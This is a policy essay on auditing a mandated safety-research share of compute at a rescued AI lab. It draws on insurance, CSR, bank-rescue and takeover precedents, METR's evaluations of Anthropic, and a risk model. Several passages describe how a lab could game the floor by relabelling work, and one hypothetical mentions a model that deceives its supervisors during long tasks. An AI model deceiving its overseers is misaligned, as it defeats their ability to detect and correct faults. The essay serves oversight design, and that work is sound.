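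Quality improvement is the hardest part of the numerator to define. A claim usually comes with a bill from a hospital or pharmacy, but a quality programme may be largely the insurer's own staff time, which would otherwise count as overhead. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rule, reduced the room for dispute by allowing a flat claim. Its *Medical Loss Ratios* (2019) explains that, starting with the reports for 2017, insurers could claim 0.8 percent of premiums as quality spending without tracking it, even if they had spent less.

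A regulator could offer a lab a similar flat credit for mixed-purpose work, but it would be far more generous relative to the required share. A credit of 0.8 percentage points is one-hundredth of an 80 percent minimum but about a sixth of a 5 percent safety minimum.

CMS checks the ratios through internal reviews and external audits, according to its *MLR Examinations*. The reviews look for omissions and obvious errors and compare each insurer's form with its state filing. The audits test every reported item against the insurer's records. The programme began in 2015 with data from 2013. CMS lists 28 audit reports for that first year and 14 for 2017, so most insurers can expect to go years without an audit.

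An audit can change the result substantially. Network Health Plan, a Wisconsin insurer, reported a ratio of 92.4 percent for its individual customers in 2017. CMS's *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination of Network Health Plan* (2025) recalculated it as 73.3 percent, so the company owed $3.77 million in rebates. The table lists the main overstatements in the numerator for those customers.

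| What the insurer overstated | Amount |
|---|---|
| Incentive and bonus payments for medical providers | $5.26 million |
| Payments to a pharmacy middleman above what the middleman paid pharmacies | $2.36 million |
| Claims from which it had not deducted drug rebates | $1.74 million |
| Fees to outside vendors, reported as claims | $0.36 million |
| Quality spending that lacked evidence or belonged to an affiliate | $0.32 million |

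Quality spending accounted for only about 2 percent of the $13.6 million correction to the numerator, although it had the vaguest definition. Most of the correction was in claims, which look easy to verify. In the insurer's large-employer business, quality spending made up about a fifth of the correction, but the recalculated ratio was still 90.2 percent, so the insurer owed no rebate. An auditor of a safety share should therefore test the items that seem easy to verify as well as the disputed ones. The pharmacy payments resemble the inflated price that a parent company could charge its safety subsidiary for compute.

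CMS published the Network Health report in December 2025, eight years after the end of the year it covered. By then the insurer no longer had adequate records to support the premium it had reported for 9 of the 27 individual policies that examiners sampled. CMS could not say whether there were further errors. Other audits found errors that made no difference to customers. For example, CMS found numerous errors in Hometown Health Providers' data for 2022, but none affected rebates.

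Even with accurate ratios, the rule would have had its main side effect, an incentive for insurers to let claims rise. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, point out that the rule caps an insurer's profit margin but not its profit in dollars. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and spends $75 on claims. To bring claims up to 80 percent of premiums, it can cut premiums to $93.75, or keep them at $100 and let claims rise to $80. Congress wanted the first outcome, but the second leaves the insurer with $20 for overhead and profit instead of $18.75.

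The economists used the introduction of the rule as a natural experiment, comparing insurers by how far below the minimum they had been. Spending on claims rose almost one for one with that distance. Their working paper, *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* (2017), found increases of 7 percent for individual insurance and 2 percent for group insurance, and no effect on premiums. Marone told the American Economic Association that part of the increase had probably lowered patients' out-of-pocket costs, but the study could not separate better coverage from higher prices paid to doctors and hospitals.

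A safety mandate is meant to raise spending, so a similar response from a lab would be a partial success if the money bought more research. It would be a failure if the lab met its minimum by paying more for the same work, for example by accepting a more expensive cloud contract for its safety team. A minimum set in weighted GPU-hours avoids this problem for compute, since a higher price doesn't add hours. Salaries and outside contracts have no equivalent unit, so a verifier would have to compare what the lab pays for safety work with what it pays for other research.

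### A minimum that became a maximum in India

India's Companies Act of 2013 required firms above certain size or profit thresholds to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit over three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR). CSR means company spending on social causes, and only activities that the law recognised counted. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* calls India the first country with such a mandate and gives the profit threshold as 50 million rupees. The rule applied from the 2014–15 financial year on a "comply-or-explain" basis, so a firm could spend less if it gave its reasons.

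Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility*, used the thresholds to study the law's effects and collected detailed spending figures by hand for a subset of large firms. They reported in their 2016 working paper that firms that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their CSR activity, while large firms that had been spending more than 2 percent cut back. According to Columbia Business School, a follow-up study by Shivaram Rajgopal and Prasanna Tantri also found that companies with heavy CSR spending reduced it after the law.

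A mandate can therefore lower total spending even if every firm complies. Suppose two firms each earn 1 billion rupees, and one spends 1 percent on social causes while the other spends 5 percent. If both move to 2 percent, their combined spending falls from 60 million rupees to 40 million. The Indian studies show that high and low spenders moved in opposite directions, but not that the national total fell. Some high spenders might have spent less even without the law, since a firm that gives an unusually large amount one year often gives less the next.

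One likely reason for the cuts is that giving no longer set a firm apart. A senior executive quoted by Columbia Business School said that charity had once built the company's reputation, but "now it's just about legal compliance". Voluntary safety research helps AI labs in a similar way, by attracting researchers and reassuring customers. If every lab had to devote at least 5 percent of its research compute to safety, a lab that had been devoting 6 percent could cut its safety compute by a sixth and still comply. A baseline clause would prevent that cut. The risk is smaller in a rescue that binds only one lab, because other labs' spending would remain voluntary. The rescued lab could still treat the minimum as its target.

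Basing the requirement on profit, as India does, would not work for a failing lab. India's rule is 2 percent of average profit over three years, so a lab with a net loss over that period would not have to spend anything. The requirement would lapse just when the lab was in most trouble and most likely to cut its safety research.

### Lending targets at two rescued banks

In 2009, the British government attached lending conditions to a bank rescue. The Treasury had already bought shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds, and in January it announced a scheme to protect banks against exceptional losses on their loans and other assets. It feared that the banks would hoard the capital this support gave them. As a condition of taking part, both banks agreed to lend more to households and businesses for two years from March 2009. The conditions set amounts in pounds rather than percentages.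 The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines government spending for Parliament, assessed the results in *The Asset Protection Scheme* (2010).

Both banks exceeded their mortgage targets in the first year but missed their business targets by a combined £30 billion. Those targets counted net lending, which is new loans minus repayments. For the second year, the Treasury switched to gross lending, which does not subtract repayments.

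| Business lending | Lloyds | RBS |
|---|---|---|
| First-year target, net | £11 billion | About £16 billion |
| First-year result, net | £3 billion | −£6.2 billion |
| First-year result, gross | £38 billion | £41 billion |
| Second-year target, gross | £44 billion | £50 billion |

The change made a large difference at RBS. The first-year figures imply that its business customers repaid about £47 billion. If they repaid as much in the second year, the bank could meet its new target of £50 billion with net lending of less than £3 billion, far below its first-year target of about £16 billion. By September 2010 both banks reported that they were on course. The Treasury had reason to switch, since businesses had repaid more than expected and the banks could not stop them. But gross lending doesn't show whether businesses owe the banks more or less than before, which is closer to what the Treasury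 wanted to influence.

A safety mandate could create the same confusion if it counted new safety projects without subtracting cancelled ones. A lab could announce 10 million GPU-hours of new safety research, close projects that had been using 12 million, and report only the new hours.

The lending commitments were also "subject to market demand", which gave the banks an escape clause. The economy shrank by 5 percent in 2009 instead of the expected 3.5 percent, and large companies raised £42 billion from the bond and stock markets, up from £8 billion the year before. The Treasury concluded that the banks had missed their targets because of a fall in demand beyond their control. The National Audit Office was less sure, citing the Bank of England's view that tight credit supply was probably the main cause of weak lending, since weak demand would normally lower banks' margins and margins had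 risen.

A lab has less excuse for a shortfall, because it doesn't need a borrower to accept its chips. It could still try to negotiate a similar clause, for instance by promising compute only for safety projects that meet its usual scientific standards. Its executives could then reject projects and blame the shortfall on a lack of good proposals.

The Treasury had foreseen the problem. In a December 2009 notice carried by Wired-GOV, the NAO already expected business lending to fall short. But the only formal sanction was to refuse to extend government guarantees for the banks' own borrowing, and the Treasury decided not to use it. For the second year, it considered tying chief executives' pay to the targets, making the banks transfer any shortfall to another lender, publicising failures, restricting bids for government work, and imposing fines. It rejected them all because it saw the difficulties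 as insurmountable. Any sanction had to be legal, credible and fast, and could not make it harder for the banks to raise capital.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the lack of sanctions "not satisfactory", the Birmingham Post reported. By then the state owned 84 percent of RBS and 43 percent of Lloyds, so taxpayers would have borne much of any fine. A government that owned shares in a lab after rescuing it would have the same conflict of interest.

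### A research floor at GKN

Melrose, a company that buys and restructures manufacturers, took over the British engineering group GKN in 2018 after a hostile and highly political bid. GKN had accused Melrose of short-term thinking. After discussions with the Business Secretary and the Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, Melrose agreed to legally enforceable commitments, according to the UK government's *Government responds to GKN/Melrose takeover*. One commitment was a minimum level of research spending.

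Melrose Industries' *Standard annual confirmation of post-offer undertakings* (2024) includes the full terms. Melrose promised that GKN's R&D spending from 2019 to 2023 would be at least 2.2 percent of its total sales for those five years. If it fell short, GKN had to spend the difference on R&D by 30 June 2024. The promise would lapse only if the Panel agreed that events beyond Melrose's control had made it impossible to keep.

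Melrose's promise defined R&D unusually carefully. British takeover rules require such promises to be specific, precise and "capable of objective assessment", as the law firm Wedlake Bell (2018) explains. Melrose counted only R&D that GKN charged as an expense in the year, using the international accounting standard for research and GKN's own accounting policies as of the end of 2017. Melrose therefore couldn't raise the figure later by broadening its definition of research. A safety contract could freeze its definition and cost-allocation rules in the same way.

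The base was looser because GKN's sales included whatever businesses the group owned at the time, and Melrose was free to buy and sell them. If it sold a division with large sales but little research, the required R&D would fall while actual research barely changed. The five-year total also allowed long periods of low spending. With steady sales of £100 a year, GKN would have to spend £11 on research over the five years, but could spend £1 in each of the first four and £7 in the fifth.

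Melrose had to appoint an independent supervisor, and chose RSM Corporate Finance. RSM agreed a work plan with the Panel, and both companies had to report to the Panel regularly. In March 2024, Melrose announced in one sentence that the final result for R&D was "at least 2.2%" of sales. It gave no amounts for research or sales, and no annual figures. The Panel may have seen a full calculation, but outsiders couldn't tell from the announcement whether GKN had spent 2.2 percent or 4 percent, or how much of the spending came in the last year.

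It's also doubtful that the promise added any research. Sharecast's *Melrose seeks to reassure government on GKN bid* describes it as matching GKN's existing spending, so it only protected against cuts. That may have been worthwhile, since critics expected Melrose to cut research, but nobody knows what Melrose would have spent without the promise.

### Definitions, checks and penalties compared

| Case | Clarity of the definition | Who checked | Consequence of a shortfall |
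|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese manufacturers | Moderate: R&D shared an accounting heading with office costs | Government ministries and the tax bureau | No tax cut |
| American insurers | High for claims, low for quality improvement | Federal examiners, sometimes years later | Rebates to customers |
| Indian companies | Moderate: the law recognised a range of social purposes | Mainly the company's own reporting | An explanation |
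| Rescued British banks | High, but the measure changed after a year | The Treasury, with a later NAO review | One formal sanction, which the Treasury did not use |
| GKN under Melrose | High, with accounting policies frozen in advance | A supervisor appointed by Melrose, reporting to the Panel | Spending the missing amount within six months |

Consequences worked best when they were automatic. An American insurer below the minimum owes a rebate set by formula, and a Chinese firm below the threshold didn't qualify for the lower tax rate. The Treasury, however, had to decide whether to punish banks it was trying to save, and it chose not to. But a formula also increases the reward for cheating near the threshold, so it needs strong checks.

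Independent checks were not always useful. RSM worked for GKN, the company it was checking, but it could monitor spending while there was still time to correct a shortfall. CMS had no stake in Network Health's result and published its calculation in detail. The public learned far more from CMS than from RSM, but CMS took eight years.

Safety research would be harder to verify than the spending in any of these cases, partly because much of it involves no outside party. A medical claim involves a hospital, a business loan involves a borrower, and a Chinese firm's purchase involves a supplier whose invoices the tax authority can compare with the firm's. A lab that runs a safety experiment on its own chips has no such counterparty, and when it rents chips, the cloud provider can confirm only that they were in use.

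A safety share also needs a finer definition than these rules did, because it has to separate safety research from other research that may use the same staff, code and chips. Research by GKN and a Chinese manufacturer counted regardless of whether it made a part stronger or cheaper. The Indian law did depend on the purpose of the spending, but an inspector can usually visit a school or clinic that a company says it has funded.

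A rescuer would also have much less data for comparison. Chen and colleagues could detect relabelling because thousands of firms reported R&D on either side of a threshold, and Cicala and colleagues could compare insurers that started at different distances from the minimum. An auditor of one rescued lab can compare it only with its own past, in a field where the methods and the mix of work change within months. If the lab's safety research doubles while its other research falls, the lab may really have changed what its researchers do, so the auditor can't assume relabelling as readily as in China, where the costs in question were office salaries and travel.

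## Who would audit the share, and what would follow a shortfall?

No outside party can confirm what a safety experiment was for, so auditing a safety share takes skill in both accounting and AI research, which few people combine. Accountants can compare chip counts with invoices, recalculate weighted GPU-hours and trace salaries to the payroll, but they can't tell whether a researcher built a training environment to study deception or to improve the next product. An AI researcher who reads the code and plans often can, but may not know how to test whether a ledger is complete.

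An accounting firm could be responsible for the totals, and a panel of AI researchers could classify the work. Similarly, a company's auditor may rely on an actuary to value pension promises but remains responsible for the opinion on the accounts.

### Agreed checks and opinions

In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the rescuer and the lab choose the checks in advance. The accountant carries them out and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, the accountant might report that six of the 400 hours of chip use they looked for were missing from the log. The rescuer then has to decide whether six missing hours are too many.

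In an examination, the accountant decides how much evidence is needed and gives an opinion on whether the lab has stated its figure fairly in all material respects. A review costs less and involves less testing, and the accountant states only that they found no sign of a material error.

An accountant can give an opinion only if the criteria are precise enough for competent people to reach similar results. AI safety has few such criteria. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone can cleanly verify. A reported safety share is closer to such a claim than most statements about risk, but only if reviewers usually agree on which work counts.

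| Part of the share | Who tests it | Suitable report |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory, cloud bills, log entries | Accountants, with a data-centre engineer | Agreed checks |
| Total research compute | Accountants | Opinion |
| Safety salaries and outside payments | Accountants for the amounts, AI researchers for the work | Opinion on the amounts |
| Purpose of the sampled projects | AI researchers | Findings, with the rate of disagreement |

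### How large an error matters

An error is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the figure. Auditors of company accounts often start with a threshold set as a percentage of profit, such as 5 percent. For a safety share, the main decision is whether the lab met the floor, so materiality depends on how far above the floor the lab claims to be.

The example lab uses 55 units of research compute and owes one-eleventh of them, or 5 units, to safety research. Suppose it reports 5.5. Its margin is

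$$S - fB = 5.5 - \frac{55}{11} = 0.5.$$

If reviewers find that more than half a unit of the claimed safety work was really capability research, the lab is in breach. If the auditor finds half a unit of capability research missing from the log, the base rises to 55.5 and the required safety work rises by only 0.045 units. An error in the safety total therefore matters 11 times as much as an equal error in the base. An auditor could tolerate an error of 1 percent of research compute (0.55 units) in the base, but an error of that size in the safety total would decide whether the lab complied.

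*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a figure close to a threshold. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". For the same reason, a lab that reports meeting its floor should have to publish its margin and the uncertainty.

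### What the auditor needs to see

The auditor needs the full job log, including the links between jobs, and the code, data and plans behind each sampled project. Budgets drawn up before the quarter are useful because they show what managers intended before they knew the quarter's figures. If executives blame a shortfall on a lack of good projects, the auditor could check that claim against the record of refused compute requests.

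The auditor should choose which staff to interview and speak to them without a manager present. In October 2026, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Unannounced checks make it harder to prepare an explanation. The auditor could pick an hour at random, record which jobs are running, and ask their owners that day what the jobs are for. A researcher who is really studying deception should be able to answer without preparation. The auditor could later compare the answer with the label the lab gives the job at the end of the quarter.

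Employees may be the only people who know that a team borrowed a partner's cluster or renamed a project. A lab could keep them quiet by threatening their vested shares, as OpenAI did in its old exit agreements. The contract should let current and former staff report directly to the auditor, cancel any confidentiality terms that would prevent this, and make retaliation a breach. Staff at a failing lab might still stay silent if they expect a report to end the rescue and put their colleagues out of work, which is one reason to choose remedies that the lab can survive.

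The access Anthropic currently gives METR would be too narrow for this audit. METR's embedded team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. If the lab ran capability research under a customer's access key, the auditor would have to look for it in invoices and payments. Without seeing the architecture, the auditor might not be able to tell whether an experiment improved the model.

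### Who appoints and pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and NDTV reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is not enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. SE Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke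 whatever authority METR has.

METR's later conduct weakens the first of these objections. In November it publicly concluded that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The objection about revocable access is stronger, because METR itself noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

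In a rescue, the contract can require the lab to give an auditor access. The rescuer would appoint the auditor for a fixed term, and only the rescuer could dismiss the auditor. The lab would pay the fee in advance into an account it doesn't control. A government that owns shares in the lab may itself prefer a favourable report, so the auditor should also report to a body without that interest, such as the legislature's auditor.

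The pool of qualified reviewers is small, and the labs recruit from it. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A rescuer could also bar reviewers from joining the lab for a year after the audit.

The security consultant Jacob Krell says of METR's embedded team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that they will examine only what they have time to reach. A safety share is easier to audit, since auditors have only one narrow question to answer and a random sample has a known margin of error. If reviewers spend three hours on each of 400 sampled blocks of compute, they still need 1,200 hours a quarter, or about two and a half people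 working full-time for 12 weeks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That is close to the effort METR put into studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

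METR described in detail the data it had seen, but Anthropic redacted that description. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the public summary, which lists test scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, records of training efficiency, spending on AI agents, headcount, staff surveys and internal analyses. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic specialists met often with METR's team, collected data for it and helped with the analysis.

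This access let METR confidently rule out one explanation, that training compute had started to grow faster. But METR's view of what might hold back further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. An auditor of a safety share should expect some labels to stay in doubt even with full access.

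METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasons for them were that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR is worried about. When it published the report, METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged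 its report did not achieve transparency about the evidence.

Both positions are reasonable for a study of how a company trains its models faster. McCandlish's argument is weaker for a safety share, because a rival learns little about training methods from knowing that 6 percent of research compute went to safety. Anthropic has published that figure, although it also gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information.

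METR had also planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capability and safety research. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, but gives no reason. If that is right, Anthropic was able to end the closest thing yet to an outside audit of its own safety share.

### What a public verdict should contain

A rescue contract could separate the result from the evidence. The auditor would give the rescuer a complete report without redactions. The public version could omit code and sensitive project details, but the lab would have no right to remove the following items:

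- the share that the lab reported and the share that the auditor calculated, with its range;
- the base, and any compute that the auditor could not trace;
- the number of sampled blocks, and how many the reviewers rejected or disagreed about;
- the shortfall in weighted GPU-hours.

The contract also needs a rule for evidence that the lab withholds from the auditor. If the lab claims 5 units of safety compute but won't let reviewers inspect one of them, the auditor should count 4. The lab would then lose credit for any compute it keeps secret, whereas Anthropic lost nothing by redacting more under its agreement with METR.

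Readers would still have to trust the panel's classifications. A second panel with the same access could reclassify part of the sample, and the auditor could publish how often the two panels agreed. This would show whether the verdict depended on one group's opinion, though outsiders still couldn't check a particular project.

### What exists in late 2026

The terms for outside evaluators have changed within a few months. In *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Soni and Mehraj describe the most restrictive of the arrangements below. The evaluators used OpenAI's devices, and company staff accompanied them on site.

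| Arrangement | Evaluators | Company's control over publication | What the evaluators may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, July–August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | A broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR's study of Anthropic, August–October | About 2.5 full-time staff | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | That they exist, and which findings depend on them |
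| METR embedded at Anthropic, announced in October | Six METR employees | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices, but narrowly defined redactions | METR may challenge them publicly |

Anthropic's embedded evaluators come closest to covering a safety share. Anthropic says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, and compute allocation is one of the three metrics it publishes. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the study METR published in November, so a new check could still happen even though METR's earlier one has ended. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those in its lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

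Sam Altman has supported giving outside evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too. The reported terms of OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other groups do not include checking how the company divides its compute.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to The National, its four measures are internal controls to monitor models during training, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee that receives the team's reports. They do not include compute allocation. A rescuer could still save time by extending the work of an auditor the lab had already appointed under the accord to cover compute allocation, provided the rescuer took over the power to dismiss that auditor.

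Illinois has an audit law and California has a registry of auditors. A rescuer shouldn't rely on either to cover a safety share. A registry may help it find an auditor, but an audit can test compute allocation only if the law or the developer's own safety framework sets a figure, as Dean and Larsen propose.

### One shortfall and four remedies

Suppose each of the example lab's units is a million GPU-hours. In one quarter the lab uses 55 million hours for research, must use 5 million of them for safety research, and reports that it did. The auditor finds that 1.5 million of the reported safety hours went to capability research. Safety research therefore received 3.5 million hours, or 6.4 percent of research compute instead of 9.1. The lab released a new model in the tenth week of the quarter, and the auditor reports six weeks after the quarter ends.

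| Remedy | What the lab would owe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make up the hours | 6.5 million safety hours next quarter instead of 5 million | The compute arrives after the release |
| Pay outside researchers | $4.5 million at a market price of $3 an hour | They can't study the lab's unreleased models |
| Withhold part of the next instalment | $15 million, if $50 million depends on meeting the floor | It weakens a lab that is already short of money |
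| Raise the floor | 10 percent of research compute for a year, or 5.5 million hours a quarter | It gives the lab more reason to relabel |

The mildest remedy is to have the lab make up the missing hours, which suits an unintended shortfall, such as one caused by a broken cluster. If the lab is growing, the contract should set the amount owed as a percentage of research compute. The missing 1.5 million hours were 2.7 percent of research compute. If that compute doubled in six months, restoring the same share would take 3 million hours. The lab should also owe more than it missed if the auditor discovers the shortfall before the lab reports it. Otherwise the lab could use safety compute for other work and return the same amount later without penalty.

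Paying outside researchers gives the money to people who had no part in the shortfall, but the size of the payment matters. The missing hours cost the lab only $1.8 million at an internal cost of $1.20 an hour, but the earlier estimate based on Anthropic's accounts suggests that a lab with enough customers could have sold them for about $12 million. A payment of $1.8 million, or even $4.5 million, would leave such a lab better off than if it had followed the rule.

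The same calculation helps to set the amount that the rescuer withholds. If the lab gains G from a shortfall and the auditor detects it with probability q, the penalty P deters it only if

$$qP > G.$$

If the lab gains $12 million from such a shortfall and the auditor would detect it half the time, the penalty has to be more than $24 million to deter the lab. The lab missed 30 percent of its requirement, so a proportional penalty would be large enough only if more than $80 million of the instalment depended on the floor, rather than $50 million. The deduction should follow automatically from the auditor's figure, so that the rescuer doesn't face the choice that Britain's Treasury faced with its banks. A threat to withhold a whole instalment would be even less credible, because withholding it could cause the collapse that the rescue was meant to prevent.

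Raising the floor to 10 percent for a year gives safety research 2 million extra hours, slightly more than the lab's shortfall. This makes sense when a lab keeps missing the target because its managers give safety research low priority. It works poorly against false labels, because a lab that relabelled 1.5 million hours to reach 5 million may relabel 2 million to reach 5.5 million. In that case the rescuer should pay for closer checks before it asks for more hours.

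None of these remedies fully replaces compute that safety researchers needed before the release. By the time the auditor reports, customers have used the new model for nine weeks. If researchers would have used the missing hours to discover that the model deceives its supervisors during long tasks, the lab could have delayed the release and retrained the model. After the release, researchers can still find the fault and correct it in an update, but they can't undo harm already done. They may also be unable to see how the fault developed if the lab deleted the model's intermediate versions. A three-month delay may matter much less for a long-term interpretability project unrelated to the release.

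The contract could therefore require an interim certificate before each major release. If the auditor found the lab 1.5 million hours short, the lab would have to provide those hours before the release. At its normal rate of 5 million hours in 13 weeks, this would take about four weeks, but the lab could shorten the wait by lending its safety team more chips. The delay would postpone revenue the lab needs to repay its rescuer. Since this might tempt the rescuer to waive the rule, only the auditor should have the power to issue the certificate.

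## How large should the share be, and would it buy safety?

An audit can establish whether a lab met the required minimum, but not whether that minimum was high enough to improve safety. Published proposals range from 5 percent to a third, and they are fractions of different totals.

### The proposed sizes

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. The AI Futures Project applies its two floors, 25 percent for safety and 70 percent for customers, to all compute. It wants companies to keep earning revenue while they do more safety research, some of which needs a lot of compute. But it offers 25 percent as an example and doesn't derive it from an estimate of what safety research needs. For a pilot, it recommends 5 to 20 percent.

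A research budget includes salaries and excludes the cost of serving customers, and "ethical use" may cover more than safety research. To compare the proposals, we can treat a third of the budget as a third of AI research compute. The example lab then needs 18.3 of its 55 research units for safety if it takes the extra safety compute from capability research. Taking it from customers instead raises the research total to 75 units, so the lab needs 25 for safety.

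| Rule for the example lab | Customers | Capability | Safety | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 45 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| A third of research compute, taken from capability research | 45 | 36.7 | 18.3 | 33% |
| A third of research compute, taken from customers | 25 | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's two floors | 70 | 5 | 25 | 83% |

The last two rules give safety research the same 25 units, but under one the lab develops stronger models as fast as before, and under the other it has a tenth of the compute for doing so.

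### What Gan's model assumes

Gan's model of this choice follows one lab through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts in every field. The lab starts with the split in the first row of the table above. At that split, the takeoff takes 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. Both numbers are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also tests 25 percent.

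The danger at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S},$$

where F is the capability of the lab's best model, Ḟ is how fast capability is rising, and S is the safety knowledge the lab has accumulated. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable in use, which adds up every month. The term k(F)Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger model. Safety knowledge reduces both.

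Knowledge grows in proportion to

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}},$$

where s is the safety share of all compute. Half of what the lab learns at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because it comes, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Raising the share fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, therefore speeds up learning by only 62 percent.

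The model also assumes, optimistically, that a year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts all later danger by about 64 percent. Nobody has measured the real rate. Gan chose this one so that a 12-month pause would match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that strict regulation of risk could lower the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent.

### Who gives up the compute

Taking extra safety compute from capability research instead of from customers delays each stronger model. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. In the baseline, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

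Customers lose out in both cases, though. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by about three days, so customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the lab will no longer need for capability research after the takeoff. Gan finds that the better source for customers depends on how much of that freed compute they could use. If they could use nearly all of it, delay would hurt them more, and the safety compute should come from their share. If they could use no more than their present 45 percent of the total, some should come from capability research. A rescued lab that has lost many customers is probably closer to the second case.

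The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already uses. If it uses more than 64 percent, it is the cheaper source regardless of how much compute customers could use later. Anthropic may be above that level, since paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026.

### From 75 to 51 percent

Gan then limits what customers may lose to 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff. If customers supply all the extra compute, this allows a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. A schedule that starts with more than a third of all compute and drops to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale takes the same amount of service from customers but lowers the probability to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger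 that follows. If the probability of catastrophe is initially 25 percent, this schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

These results come from an assumed scenario, so they can't show how much risk a real floor would remove. They are more useful for comparing rules under the same assumptions.

Gan finds that a constant share loses little unless safety work also advances capability, but this finding compares constant shares only with one another. The front-loaded schedule still does almost 7 points better. The remaining risk can also be high, and in one variant, where danger continues after the takeoff, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

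### If people and ideas are scarcer than chips

A lab could give its safety team 25 units of compute when the team has good experiments for only 8. The rest would go to larger runs from which the team would learn little. How much this matters depends on Gan's assumption that half of safety learning uses dedicated compute. The table shows what happens if only a tenth of that learning does, with capability research held at 50 percent and customers supplying the compute. Gan reports the 75 and 58 percent figures, and the others follow from the same equations.

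| Constant safety share of all compute | Risk if half of learning uses dedicated compute | Risk if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 65% | 73% |
| 14.8% | 58% | 72% |
| 25% | 46% | 69% |

If a tenth is more accurate, even the AI Futures Project's 25 percent share achieves less than a 10 percent share does under Gan's assumption. Returns diminish in both columns, so the first few percentage points matter most.

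There is some evidence that compute has constrained safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers complained that they had too little. AI agents can also turn compute into research labour, although people still have to choose the questions and check the answers. A rescuer who doesn't know which column is right could start with a modest compute floor and add a spending floor, which the lab can meet by hiring researchers. The rescuer could then raise the compute floor if the scheduler's records show that worthwhile safety jobs are waiting for chips.

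### Rewarding use instead of results

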